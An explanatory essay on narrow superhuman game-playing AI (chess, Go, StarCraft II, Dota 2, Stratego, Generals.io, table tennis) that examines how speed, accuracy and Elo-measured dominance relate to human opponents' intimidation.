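# Which Cognitive Advantages Make Narrow Superhuman AI Intimidating to Human Opponents

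## What narrow superhuman AI is, and what "intimidating" means here

Narrow superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that beats the best human players at one bounded skill and may be useless at anything else. The usual example is a chess program such as Stockfish, which outplays every grandmaster but can do nothing except play chess. The word "narrow" distinguishes such systems from general intelligence, the human ability to take on a very wide range of tasks. This distinction predates most of the systems it now describes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 of systems that perform particular functions at human level or better, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who remarked that many machines and animals already outdo people in narrow domains.

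*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), grades AI systems by how well they perform and how many tasks they cover. Narrow systems perform one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and they are compared with people who have the relevant skill. A chess program, for example, is compared with chess players rather than the general public. A Competent system (Level 2), such as the voice assistant Siri, does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and an Exceptional one reaches the 99th. A Superhuman system (Level 5) outperforms everyone.

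This scale defines "superhuman" more strictly than ordinary usage does. Level 5 includes Stockfish, the game program AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Deep Blue, which beat a world chess champion, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the top few Go players, are at Level 4. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, but the match scores give some support for the lower level: Deep Blue won by a single point over six games, and AlphaGo lost one game in five. The looser usage, which counts both as superhuman, better fits a question about human opponents. That question also excludes AlphaFold, which doesn't compete against people.

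The landmark contests began in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, followed in 2017. Papers on the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus appeared in 2018 and 2019. By April 2019, AlphaStar had beaten professionals at StarCraft II and OpenAI Five had beaten professionals at Dota 2, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between people and game programs. Google DeepMind (2022) presented DeepNash, which plays Stratego, and Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace, a table tennis robot, beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. Ataraxos had beaten Pim Niemeijer at Stratego by August 2025, and MIT announced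 the result on 30 September 2026 in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

### What "superhuman" has meant in practice

Developers have used different standards for calling an AI "superhuman". The oldest is victory over one champion. In a recent case, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the most decorated player in the history of Stratego, a board wargame with concealed pieces. This standard is weak because the result depends on one person's form over a small number of games.

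A broader test is to top a ladder, the public ranking on a gaming site, where the program plays whoever the site pairs it with. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put their agent on the ladder of Generals.io, a strategy game in which players move armies over a map they see only in part. Over two months it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also lost about three in ten games against the highest-rated band of humans, and 67 of 256 against the player the community regards as the best ever. They define superhuman as ranking first in every standing, ranking first under every recomputed rating, and being significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. A high ranking alone is not enough, since DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online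 Stratego site, while people remained the better players.

None of these systems is superhuman in the strictest sense, which would mean never losing. A program could come near that only in a solved game, where the result of perfect play is known. In *Dissecting “super-human performance” of AlphaGo*, hyu2000 points out that Go is solved on a 5-by-5 board but not on the full 19-by-19 board, so the best Go programs are better than people but not perfect. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games during four days of public play, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row. The standard hardly makes sense in Stratego, where good play requires a lot of deliberate randomness, so a competent player will beat a much stronger one more often than in chess.

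### How these systems choose a move

Four terms describe most of how these systems work, and noughts and crosses can illustrate them. Suppose crosses has opened in the top left corner and noughts has replied in the middle of the top row. It is crosses' turn, with seven squares free.

A policy is the learned rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. In this position, a good policy would put most of its probability on the centre square. An evaluation is an estimate of how good a position is, made without playing it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, this position should score close to 1 for crosses. Search means working through possible moves and replies before choosing. A cross in the centre threatens the diagonal, so noughts must block in the bottom right corner. A third cross, in the middle of the left column, then threatens both that column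 and the middle row. Noughts can block only one of them, so searching five moves ahead proves that crosses can win.

Self-play is training in which a system plays against copies of itself. It starts with more or less random moves. After each game, it makes the moves that led to wins more probable and adjusts its evaluations towards the actual results. Over many thousands of games, it learns to rate the centre square highest without anyone programming that in.

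Search alone is enough for noughts and crosses, but Go has too many possibilities. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* puts the number at about 10^360, against about 10^120 for chess. AlphaGo therefore used its policy to narrow down the moves worth considering and its evaluation to avoid playing every line to the end, and searched what was left. The policy first learned to imitate human moves, from 30 million positions in 160,000 recorded games, and then learned from self-play. Other systems combine these parts differently. Deep Blue used an evaluation written by human experts and searched 200 million positions a second, while the Generals.io agent learned its policy from self-play with no human games.

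### Dominance, and how to measure it

Dominance means winning so regularly that the best human opponents have little chance on equal terms. The size of each win is a poor guide to it. AlphaGo would take a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty, so a narrow margin may hide a very large difference in strength. What counts is how often the program wins, and the usual measure of that is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results:

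expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The expected score is the share of game points the player is predicted to win, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. For a player rated 400 points higher, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Equal ratings give 50%, a 200-point lead gives 76%, and an 800-point lead gives 99%.

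*CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, derives the Elo rating formula from betting odds. If one player's odds of beating a typical opponent are 3 to 1 and another's are 1 to 1, the first should beat the second at odds of 3 to 1, which is the first player's odds divided by the second's. Writing the odds as powers of ten turns that division into subtraction, so only the difference in ratings matters. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, a convention Elo chose so that a 200-point advantage would mean a score of roughly 75%.

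Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and found it largely accurate. The formula leaves out the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points. Human underdogs did somewhat better than it predicts when the rating gap was large, but in nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, the weaker program did worse than predicted.

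Running the formula backwards also gives the lead that a given result implies, which puts the different meanings of "superhuman" on one scale.

| Contest | Share of the points | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 58% of 6 games | about 60 |
| Generals.io agent against the top-regarded human | 74% of 256 games | about 180 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 80% of 5 games | about 240 |
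| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 85% of 20 games | about 300 |
| OpenAI Five against the public, 2019 | 99.4% | about 890 |

These figures are rough, especially those from short matches. If Lee had won one more game, AlphaGo's implied lead would have fallen from 240 points to 70. The OpenAI Five figure is for games against all comers, not champions. The games also differ, and luck and deliberate randomness pull scores towards 50%. Even so, Deep Blue in 1997 was superhuman only in the sense that it beat the champion, and its 58% score was far from dominant.

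Ratings from separate pools need even more care, because an Elo number has a definite meaning only within the pool that produced it. Berg's programs had ratings up to 3,496, earned against one another, while the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, had a rating of 2,872, earned against people. If both ratings came from the same pool, the gap would predict a 97% score for the program.

### Intimidation is a fact about the opponent

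Intimidation is the effect of an opponent's believed strength on a person's confidence, effort or choice of play. It cannot be read from a table of results, because it depends on what the person believes, which can differ greatly from the opponent's actual strength. Lee Sedol had seen the five games in which AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, and on that basis he expected to win 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1. He lost 4–1 to a version that had improved a great deal since those games. AlphaGo was probably the stronger player on the eve of the match, yet Lee was not intimidated. Conversely, a player may give up against a mediocre program after hearing that it is unbeatable.

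Intimidation has three observable signs. One is that the person expects to lose, which a forecast or bet before the game will show. After losing to Ace, the Olympic table tennis medallist Miu Hirano asked, "Is there really anyone who can beat this?" Because she said this after the match, it cannot show what she believed while playing.

People may also play differently against the machine than against an equally strong human, for instance by avoiding complicated positions they would normally welcome. This sign is easy to misread because a change of style can be sensible. Niemeijer, for example, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had twenty games to look for a weakness, so he had reason to experiment. Any experiments would be a sign of intimidation only if they came from a loss of nerve rather than a plan.

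The remaining sign is reduced effort, such as less preparation, less thought per move, or earlier resignation. Good match conditions make this less likely. Sokota and colleagues paid Niemeijer $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and spread the games over three weeks to prevent fatigue. Under those terms, indifference is unlikely to explain the 15–1 score.

Intimidation can in turn inflate dominance. If fear makes a player perform worse, the match score overstates the machine's skill. Canaan and colleagues list this among the ways such contests are unequal, because a program doesn't get nervous. They see no practical remedy, since adding random errors to the program at tense moments would defeat the purpose of building a strong one. The Go champion Ke Jie, who also lost to AlphaGo, said psychological factors may be "the weakest part of human beings".

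### Five candidate advantages and three ways to isolate one

A machine could outperform the best people in any of five ways. It could react sooner and act more often (speed), make fewer mistakes (accuracy), look further ahead through search (planning), value positions and pick out promising moves better through evaluation and policy (judgement), or guess what the opponent conceals while giving little away (handling hidden information). Most of the systems above have several of these advantages at once, so a lopsided score alone isn't enough to determine which ones led to the win.

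Researchers can isolate an advantage by equalising it between humans and machines. In Generals.io, every player gets one action per half-second turn, so the agent cannot win by issuing more commands. For AlphaStar's live match, DeepMind made the agent move a camera around the map as a person must, whereas earlier versions had observed all the visible parts of the map at once. But equalising is seldom complete. OpenAI Five had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a human's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noted that it still interrupted spells in ways that looked impossible for people. Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest would need an opponent that was in effect a flesh-and-blood human.

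Another method is to remove the advantage from the system and measure how much weaker it becomes. Go programs that had tree search without AlphaGo's learned networks could not compete at world-class level, which is evidence that search alone does not explain AlphaGo's results. But the parts depend on one another. A search that relies on a good evaluation may play far worse without it, and the drop in strength then measures the combination, so the losses from removing each part in turn need not add up to the whole lead.

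The third method is to give the human a handicap, such as extra stones in Go or a chess game in which the machine starts without one of its pieces. The handicap needed to even the score measures the machine's overall lead in terms a player can feel, but it doesn't show where that lead comes from. Giving the human more of a single resource is more informative. For example, if extra thinking time closes most of the gap, much of the machine's lead came from speed, but if it closes almost none, the lead must come from something else.

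## Speed: faster reactions and more actions

"Speed" covers three abilities. Reaction latency is the time between an event and the response to it. Action rate is the number of commands a player carries out, measured in actions per minute (APM). Thinking speed is how much a player works out between actions. A chess program calculates very fast, but it makes one move per turn like its opponent and gains nothing by replying instantly. In a real-time game like StarCraft II, where players command armies without taking turns, all three abilities matter. Low latency lets players answer an attack as it begins, and a high action rate lets them direct two battles at once or pull each damaged unit out of a fight separately.

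### How Ace reacts in 20 milliseconds

Ace, Sony's table tennis robot, has the biggest measured latency advantage. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives its latency from camera to movement as 20.2 milliseconds, against roughly 230 for elite players. A fast shot, at 20 metres a second, would travel about 40 centimetres before Ace responds and 4.6 metres before an elite player does, on a table 2.74 metres long. Players have somewhat longer than this suggests, because they stand back from the table and the ball slows in the air. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, puts the time they have at less than half a second. A person uses up about half of that before starting to respond, and so has to guess part of the shot in advance.

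Ace combines the views of nine cameras around the court, each taking 200 pictures a second, to locate the ball in three dimensions to within millimetres. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that perception takes 10.2 milliseconds, about half of the total latency of 20.2 milliseconds. Techlicious's *Sony ping pong robot beats pros* gives about 10 milliseconds as the reaction time of the whole system and calls it 22 times faster than a human's. Based on the total latency, Ace is about 11 times faster.

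Ace needs to know the ball's spin as well as its position and velocity to predict where it will go, because spin bends its flight and changes the bounce. Ace has three more sensors for measuring spin. Each pixel in them sends a signal only when its brightness changes, which avoids the blur of an ordinary camera. Movable mirrors and a telephoto lens keep the sensors pointed at the ball, and the system measures spin up to 700 times a second by tracking the printed logo as it turns.

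The policy, a neural network, uses the estimates of position, velocity and spin to issue a new movement about every 32 milliseconds, so it can revise its stroke around fifteen times during a half-second flight. Sony AI also quotes 1,000 control cycles a second, which presumably refers to the motor commands that carry out each movement. The arm has two sliding joints and six rotating ones, and returns the ball at up to 19.6 metres a second.

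Ace learned its strokes in simulation, partly through self-play. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how well each rally was going. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy received only imperfect readings like those from real sensors. With the critic's guidance, the policy learned to combine those readings and anticipate the ball's path, so part of what looks like quick reaction in Ace is learned prediction. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had not believed this approach would work on a physical robot.

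### What low latency won, and what it didn't

In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had each played for over ten years and trained for about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals, though it took one game from them. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), Ace won points with varied spin rather than simply with faster shots. Sony AI (2026) reported that Ace returned over 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians a second (about 4,300 revolutions a minute), a little under half of the most that professionals produce. Rallies averaged 5 shots, against 3.9 when people played each other. Ace also won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who won eight between them from theirs.

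The lack of faster shots was partly deliberate. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told the Associated Press that a superhuman table tennis robot would be "very easy" to build, since a machine could fire the ball back faster than anyone can return it. *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the team tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's. The team placed no similar limit on Ace's perception. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, praised the achievement but complained of "sledgehammer techniques," saying that a person with two eyes has little chance against a machine that sees the whole court.

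Billingsley has a point that affects how to read the match statistics. A player who knows earlier where the ball is going has more time to position the racket, so low latency leads to fewer misses. Ace's consistent returns are therefore not evidence that it won through accuracy instead of speed. In one rally against an elite player, the ball clipped the net and changed course, which would have left a person very little time to adjust. Ace adjusted its stroke, returned the ball and won the point.

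Ace also hits the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, which leaves the opponent less time to recover. This habit emerged in training without anyone programming it. Dürr dislikes it because it may limit the variety of shots.

Ace lost two matches to professionals even though it reacted about eleven times faster than they did, so fast reactions alone weren't enough to ensure a win. According to Walia, the professionals exploited its limited reach and speed of movement, and its difficulty with extreme or deceptive shots.

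### What changed before the wins over ranked professionals

Ace beat one of two professionals in December 2025. Sony AI reports that Ace played eight more between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven of them.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's win rate | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | Women's 195 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | Women's 32 | 75%, then 100% | No |
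| Ono | Men's 296 | 0% | No |
| Okano | Men's 179 | 100% | No |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | Women's 5 | 100% | Yes |

Ace's win rate never fell below 75% against the women, but its results against the men were mixed. Miu Hirano thought that a male player with more power or a better serve could break through its defence. In these matches Ace's shots were about as fast as the professionals', and it still could not produce their heaviest spin, so it did not win by hitting the ball harder.

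Lower latency is also an unlikely explanation. Ball detection time fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Sony AI counts this among the improvements, but a ball travelling at 20 metres a second moves only 3 centimetres in the time saved. Ace already had a lead of about 210 milliseconds when it lost to professionals in 2025.

Much else changed over the same year. The policy network doubled in size to about 4.5 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the critic grew eightfold to about 51.5 million. A single policy replaced several separate networks and could play nine kinds of shot, combining three directions of aim with three types of spin. The training shots now included some recorded in matches against professionals. The engineers improved the simulation of how the ball flies, bounces and leaves the racket. They also found a better way to search for strong serves, and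 mirrored each serve so that Ace could deliver it from either side of the table. They cut more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base and fitted stronger motors to two of its joints.

As the training shots approached professional level, Ace had less time to reach the ball, so the engineers added a reward for moving early towards the place where it would need to hit. This suggests that the bottleneck was the speed of the arm, not the cameras. Hirano also remarked that the robot seemed to be waiting for the ball.

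No published test separates these causes. The engineers could run one by adding an artificial delay to Ace's cameras and changing nothing else. If Ace still beat professionals at a latency of 230 milliseconds, its reactions could not explain its wins. Without such a test, the evidence suggests only that very low latency probably made Ace competitive, and that improvements in control, anticipation and movement enabled it to beat professionals.

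### AlphaStar and the dispute over bursts

Researchers have limited machine speed more often in video games, where adding a delay or a cap takes only a few lines of code. Without such limits, agents can act much faster than people. According to *At Human Speed* (2018), an agent that acts on every second frame of a game performs 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. *StarCraft II* (2017) puts ordinary human play at 30 to 300 actions a minute, with professionals often spiking above 500. The two figures for professionals are consistent because a player can exceed 500 for a few seconds without sustaining that rate.

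DeepMind limited AlphaStar because StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on the system, argues that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Very fast reactions are also among the things that make a program's play look artificial, according to Canaan and colleagues, and *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) notes that superhuman action rates prompt accusations of unfair play.

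In January 2019 DeepMind presented ten games between AlphaStar and two professionals, TLO and MaNa. AlphaStar had won all ten. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, and took about 350 milliseconds on average to respond. Vinyals and Silver, two of its researchers, explained on Reddit that AlphaStar chose in advance how long to wait before acting again. It had first learned those waiting times from human games, so it typically clicked at a human-like rate.

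Critics worried more about AlphaStar's peak speed than its average speed. DeepMind had capped it at 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods. That still allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and AlphaStar could make most of them in a single second if it then slowed down. A second or two of precise control can decide a fight in StarCraft. A player who moves a dozen units individually in that time may win the game, and the burst hardly affects their average for the match.

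Raw action counts are also misleading because actions differ in value. Professionals' counts include repeated commands and rapid clicks made out of habit, whereas almost every action by AlphaStar could do something useful and land exactly where intended. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* therefore argues that a fair comparison has to consider mouse accuracy, camera control, and whether the actions occur in combat. It also says that the effect of these differences on the result is hard to determine. MaNa won a later live game against a version that had to move a camera, but one game against a prototype with only a week of training is weak evidence.

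DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it tested later in 2019. Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft II AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players* reports a maximum of 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds and a delay of 110 milliseconds between seeing a frame and acting on it. The new cap equals 264 actions a minute, less than half the rate allowed by the old five-second limit. Vinyals said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* that limits over longer windows also kept the average reasonable. TLO, who had lost to the earlier version, said that the new one had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman".

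Under these limits AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of players (the figure in Vice's headline is a mistake). So it did not need superhuman bursts to play extremely well, but it no longer showed dominance over the best professionals. The bursts may have made the difference between a very strong player and one that won ten games out of ten, but the published results cannot confirm this because DeepMind changed the training as well as the limits.

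### What happens when researchers slow the reactions

In a second case, an early version of OpenAI Five reacted in about 80 milliseconds. OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds before a public match in August 2018, and said it had seen no evidence that the system played differently. It attributed the system's strength to teamwork more than reflexes. In April 2019, the system with slower reactions beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

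That is good evidence that OpenAI Five didn't depend on reacting in 80 milliseconds, but weaker evidence that its reactions no longer helped. People take about 200 milliseconds to react when they are waiting for one signal and have one response ready. In a game they also have to notice the event, decide how to respond and move the mouse. A system that does all this in 200 milliseconds every time still has an advantage over a person who can do so only at their best, which fits Mike Cook's complaint about how OpenAI Five interrupted spells.

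DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents reacted to opponents more than twice as fast as humans did. In this video game, two teams try to take each other's flag, and a player can tag an opponent to send them back to their base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) measured the time between an opponent's appearance and the attempt to tag them. The agents took 258 milliseconds on average and the humans took 559. The gap was wider for successful tags, which took the agents 233 milliseconds and the humans 627.

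The researchers then slowed the agents' successful tags. Average response times of up to 375 milliseconds had no effect on the agents' chance of winning, so they evidently reacted faster than they needed to. At 448 milliseconds, their win rate fell to 85%. That is still much faster than the human average of 627 milliseconds, so the test never compared agents and people at equal speed.

In a separate test, the researchers reduced the agents' aim to roughly human accuracy without retraining them. The agents won less often, though still more often than the humans. Each test removed only one advantage, either fast reactions or accurate aim, and the agents might not have kept winning without both.

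Delay can do more damage to a system that has not been prepared for it. *At Human Speed* gave learning agents a human-like reaction time in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game, and their performance dropped quickly. The agents were acting on an old picture of the game, so an opponent could move before a punch landed. The researchers then added a model that predicted the present state from the delayed picture and the actions the agent had chosen but that had not yet taken effect. With this model, the agents could compete with professional players again. Ace and human players anticipate in a similar way. Good prediction can therefore partly make up for slow reactions, and a test that only adds a delay may underestimate what the system could do after retraining.

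In November 2025 Elon Musk suggested a stricter contest, in which xAI's Grok 5, a general-purpose model, would play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. It would watch the screen through a camera, with eyesight, reaction time and click rate no better than a person's. The match has not taken place, and in November 2026 Musk was still predicting what Grok 5 would be able to do within two or three months.

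### Equal action rates without equal thinking

The Generals.io agent offers a cleaner comparison because both sides play in the same half-second turns. In each turn a player may move one group of soldiers to a neighbouring square or pass, and both players' moves take effect at the same time, so an action burst like AlphaStar's is impossible. The agent still won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and beat Mithraaaa, the community's most highly regarded player, by 189 games to 67.

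People can keep up with this tempo reasonably well. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games from the site, containing about 6.3 million moves over 3.9 million turns. Each game had two players, so on average a player moved on about four turns in five. Some of the passes were no doubt deliberate, but even if none were, the agent's advantage in action rate would be at most about a quarter, far less than the gap between an unrestricted agent and a StarCraft professional.

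The older bots on the same site show that machine speed is not enough to beat the best humans at Generals.io. Human.exe follows hand-written rules and tries about thirty plans in order of priority each turn. It reacts at machine speed and never misclicks, but its rating peaked at 77 during the test, while Mithraaaa's reached 106. The new agent beat Human.exe 13–0. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, an earlier learned bot, and lost the other to a connection failure.

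The agent's real improvement over them came from training. It played against itself for seven days on four graphics processors, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. At first the researchers placed the two players' bases, called generals, only a few squares apart, because an agent still moving at random would almost never find a distant one. They increased the distance as the agent improved. They also kept only a quarter of the moves from each batch of training games, choosing those that had turned out much better or worse than expected. In their tests, this roughly halved the computation needed for each round of training.

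The network that played the public games used an average of the weights from about the last thousand rounds, rather than the latest weights. From the 4,000th round onwards, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the one with the latest weights, enough for an expected score of 59% against it. Both networks are the same size and take the same time to choose a move, so averaging made the agent stronger without making it any faster.

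But a shared clock does not equalise thinking speed. The agent ran on a laptop without a graphics processor and took a median of 32 milliseconds to choose a move, about 6% of the turn. In that time it processed the whole visible map, which can have up to 529 squares, and gave a probability to each of nine options on every square. It also had exact records of the opponent's army and territory totals over the previous 512 turns, more than four minutes of play. A human gets the same half-second to look at part of the map, remember the rest, choose a move and enter it. If Mithraaaa did much better with five seconds a turn for both sides, that would show that the agent's lead owes a lot to thinking speed, but Straka and colleagues report no games at a slower tempo.

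Some players would object that such a test removes the skill the game rewards. A former semi-professional StarCraft player, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, calls the whole debate over action rates misguided, because being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. On this view, a professional immediately sees a move that a weak player needs seconds to find, and AlphaStar is faster still. This is a reasonable defence of AlphaStar's wins as fair. It also means that a cap on clicks leaves one of AlphaStar's main advantages in place, because it can still choose each permitted click faster than a person can.

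## Accuracy: making fewer mistakes than people

Accuracy means making fewer and smaller mistakes. In table tennis it is hard to separate from speed, since Ace's consistent returns came partly from its early reading of the ball. The two are easier to separate in chess and Go, because players take turns. Game records also contain every move, so researchers can score millions of moves individually.

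### How researchers score a chess move

The scoring relies on a chess engine, a program such as Stockfish that evaluates positions and finds moves. Engines score positions in centipawns, and 100 centipawns is roughly the value of one pawn. If the best available move would leave a player at +30 and the player chooses one that leaves them at −50, the centipawn loss of that move is 80. The average centipawn loss is the mean of these losses over all of the player's moves.

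The average hides a good deal. A player who loses 20 centipawns on each of 40 moves has the same average as one who loses 10 on 39 of them and 410 on the other, but the second player has probably thrown the game away. The same loss also matters more in some positions than in others. For this reason *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, uses a formula from the chess site Lichess that turns an evaluation of *c* centipawns into an estimated chance of winning:

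chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*))

A drop from 0 to −100 centipawns lowers a player's winning chances by about 9 percentage points, but a drop from +800 to +700 lowers them by only 2, because the player is winning comfortably either way.

Elo ratings depend on results, so they rise when an opponent happens to blunder. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tried to measure strength from the moves alone. They took games between players of nearly equal rating, at every hundred points from 1600 to 2700, and had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. They then fitted a formula for how likely players at each level are to choose each move. A move that is worse than the best one by δ pawns gets the weight

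*y* = e^(−(δ/*s*)^*c*)

Here *s* is the player's sensitivity, with a smaller value meaning that the player notices smaller differences, and *c* (no longer centipawns) is their consistency in avoiding inferior moves. If the best move has probability *p*, each other move has probability *p*^(1/*y*), and *p* is set so that the probabilities add up to one. In a level position with only two legal moves, one of them a pawn worse, a 2700 player would choose the worse move about 10% of the time and a 1600 player about 21%. These percentages come from the fitted values and an adjustment that shrinks large differences.

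In the games themselves, players rated 2700 made the engine's first choice 56% of the time and lost an average of 0.056 pawns a move, after the same adjustment. Players rated 1600 made it 43% of the time and lost 0.137. The two groups differ by only about 0.08 pawns a move on this scale, which understates the damage done by big blunders, yet the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player would score 99.8%.

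### Judging people by an engine

This method is circular if the aim is to show that engines are more accurate than people, because an engine marked against its own evaluations would make no mistakes. Regan and Haworth's engine, Rybka, was also not clearly stronger than the players it marked. Based on an estimate from one of its designers, it played at about 2650 to 2700 at the setting they used.

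Modern engines are far stronger. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) defend them as a benchmark for that reason, but concede that they are imperfect. For example, *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest engines, missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of that search on a single first move.

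Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players with engine recommendations and found that the quality of those decisions had risen steadily over four decades. Some of the rise may only show that players' moves became more like an engine's, since the later players had learned from engines similar to the one used to score them.

A simple count of errors in Go can be badly misleading. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used the program KataGo to evaluate 200 games between human professionals and 200 between other Go programs. When they counted every move that lost more than three points as an error, the programs erred on 21% of moves and the professionals on 5%. But a program that is winning easily will give away points to make the win safer, and one that is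 losing hopelessly will often play on with desperate moves where a person would resign. When the researchers stopped each game's count as soon as either side's chance of winning passed 90%, the programs' error rate fell to 2.1%, against 4.4% for the professionals. Even this comparison may overstate the programs' accuracy, because KataGo shares their basic design.

Researchers can use endgame tablebases to identify some human errors without relying on a chess engine's evaluation. A tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with a small number of pieces. Programmers build it by working backwards from checkmates and other finished positions. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used a tablebase covering up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a winning position into a draw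 or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Six-piece positions arise only at the end of a game, so this method can't measure errors in the openings and middlegames that decide most games.

### How small error rates compound

If a player has a probability *p* of making a serious error on each move, the chance of at least one error in *n* moves is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over a game, a small difference in *p* becomes a large difference in that chance.

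| Chance of a serious error per move | At least one in a 40-move game | At least one in 20 such games |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 55% |

A player who makes a mistake on 2% of moves and one who does so on 0.1% both look reliable on any single move, but the first makes as many mistakes in one game as the second makes in twenty, on average.

Human errors cluster, but the formula assumes that every move carries the same risk, whatever came before it. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, found that players in online games lost an average of 60 centipawns a move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 when they had less than 5%. Like the formula, Regan and Haworth's model treats moves as independent, though they acknowledge that real moves often belong to a plan.

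Clustering of errors within a game makes little difference to the chance of making at least one. With a risk of 0.5% on each of the first thirty moves and 6.5% on each of the last ten, the average is still 2% and the chance is 56%. Clustering between games matters more. If a player's risk is 0.4% a move on good days and 3.6% on equally frequent bad days, the average is again 2%, but only 46% of games contain an error. A program's errors can cluster too. A program that misjudges a certain kind of position may do so every time it arises, as gross errors by superhuman Go programs have shown.

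The formula also treats all serious errors as equal. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) played two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, against each other and let a full-strength copy replace a few of White's moves. Replacing one well-chosen move raised White's score from 51% to 71%, and replacing two raised it to 82%. Replacing five moves at random raised it only to 59%. At this level, one or two moves often decide a game, and a steady player gains mainly by getting those right. Keren's players were programs, and people may spread their errors differently.

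### What makes people err

Anderson and colleagues compared the player's skill, the time remaining, and the difficulty of the position as possible causes of error. They used 24.6 million amateur positions from an online chess server and 880,000 from top-level tournaments. They measured difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that are blunders.

They then tried to predict whether an amateur had blundered, using a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based only on the difficulty of the position were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't improve the prediction. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

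Skill still matters. The top players behaved as if they were about 100 times more likely to pick any given sound move than any given blunder, while for the amateurs the factor was about 15. Among players facing the same position, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In games with three minutes a side, the blunder rate stayed nearly flat until about ten seconds remained, then rose sharply.

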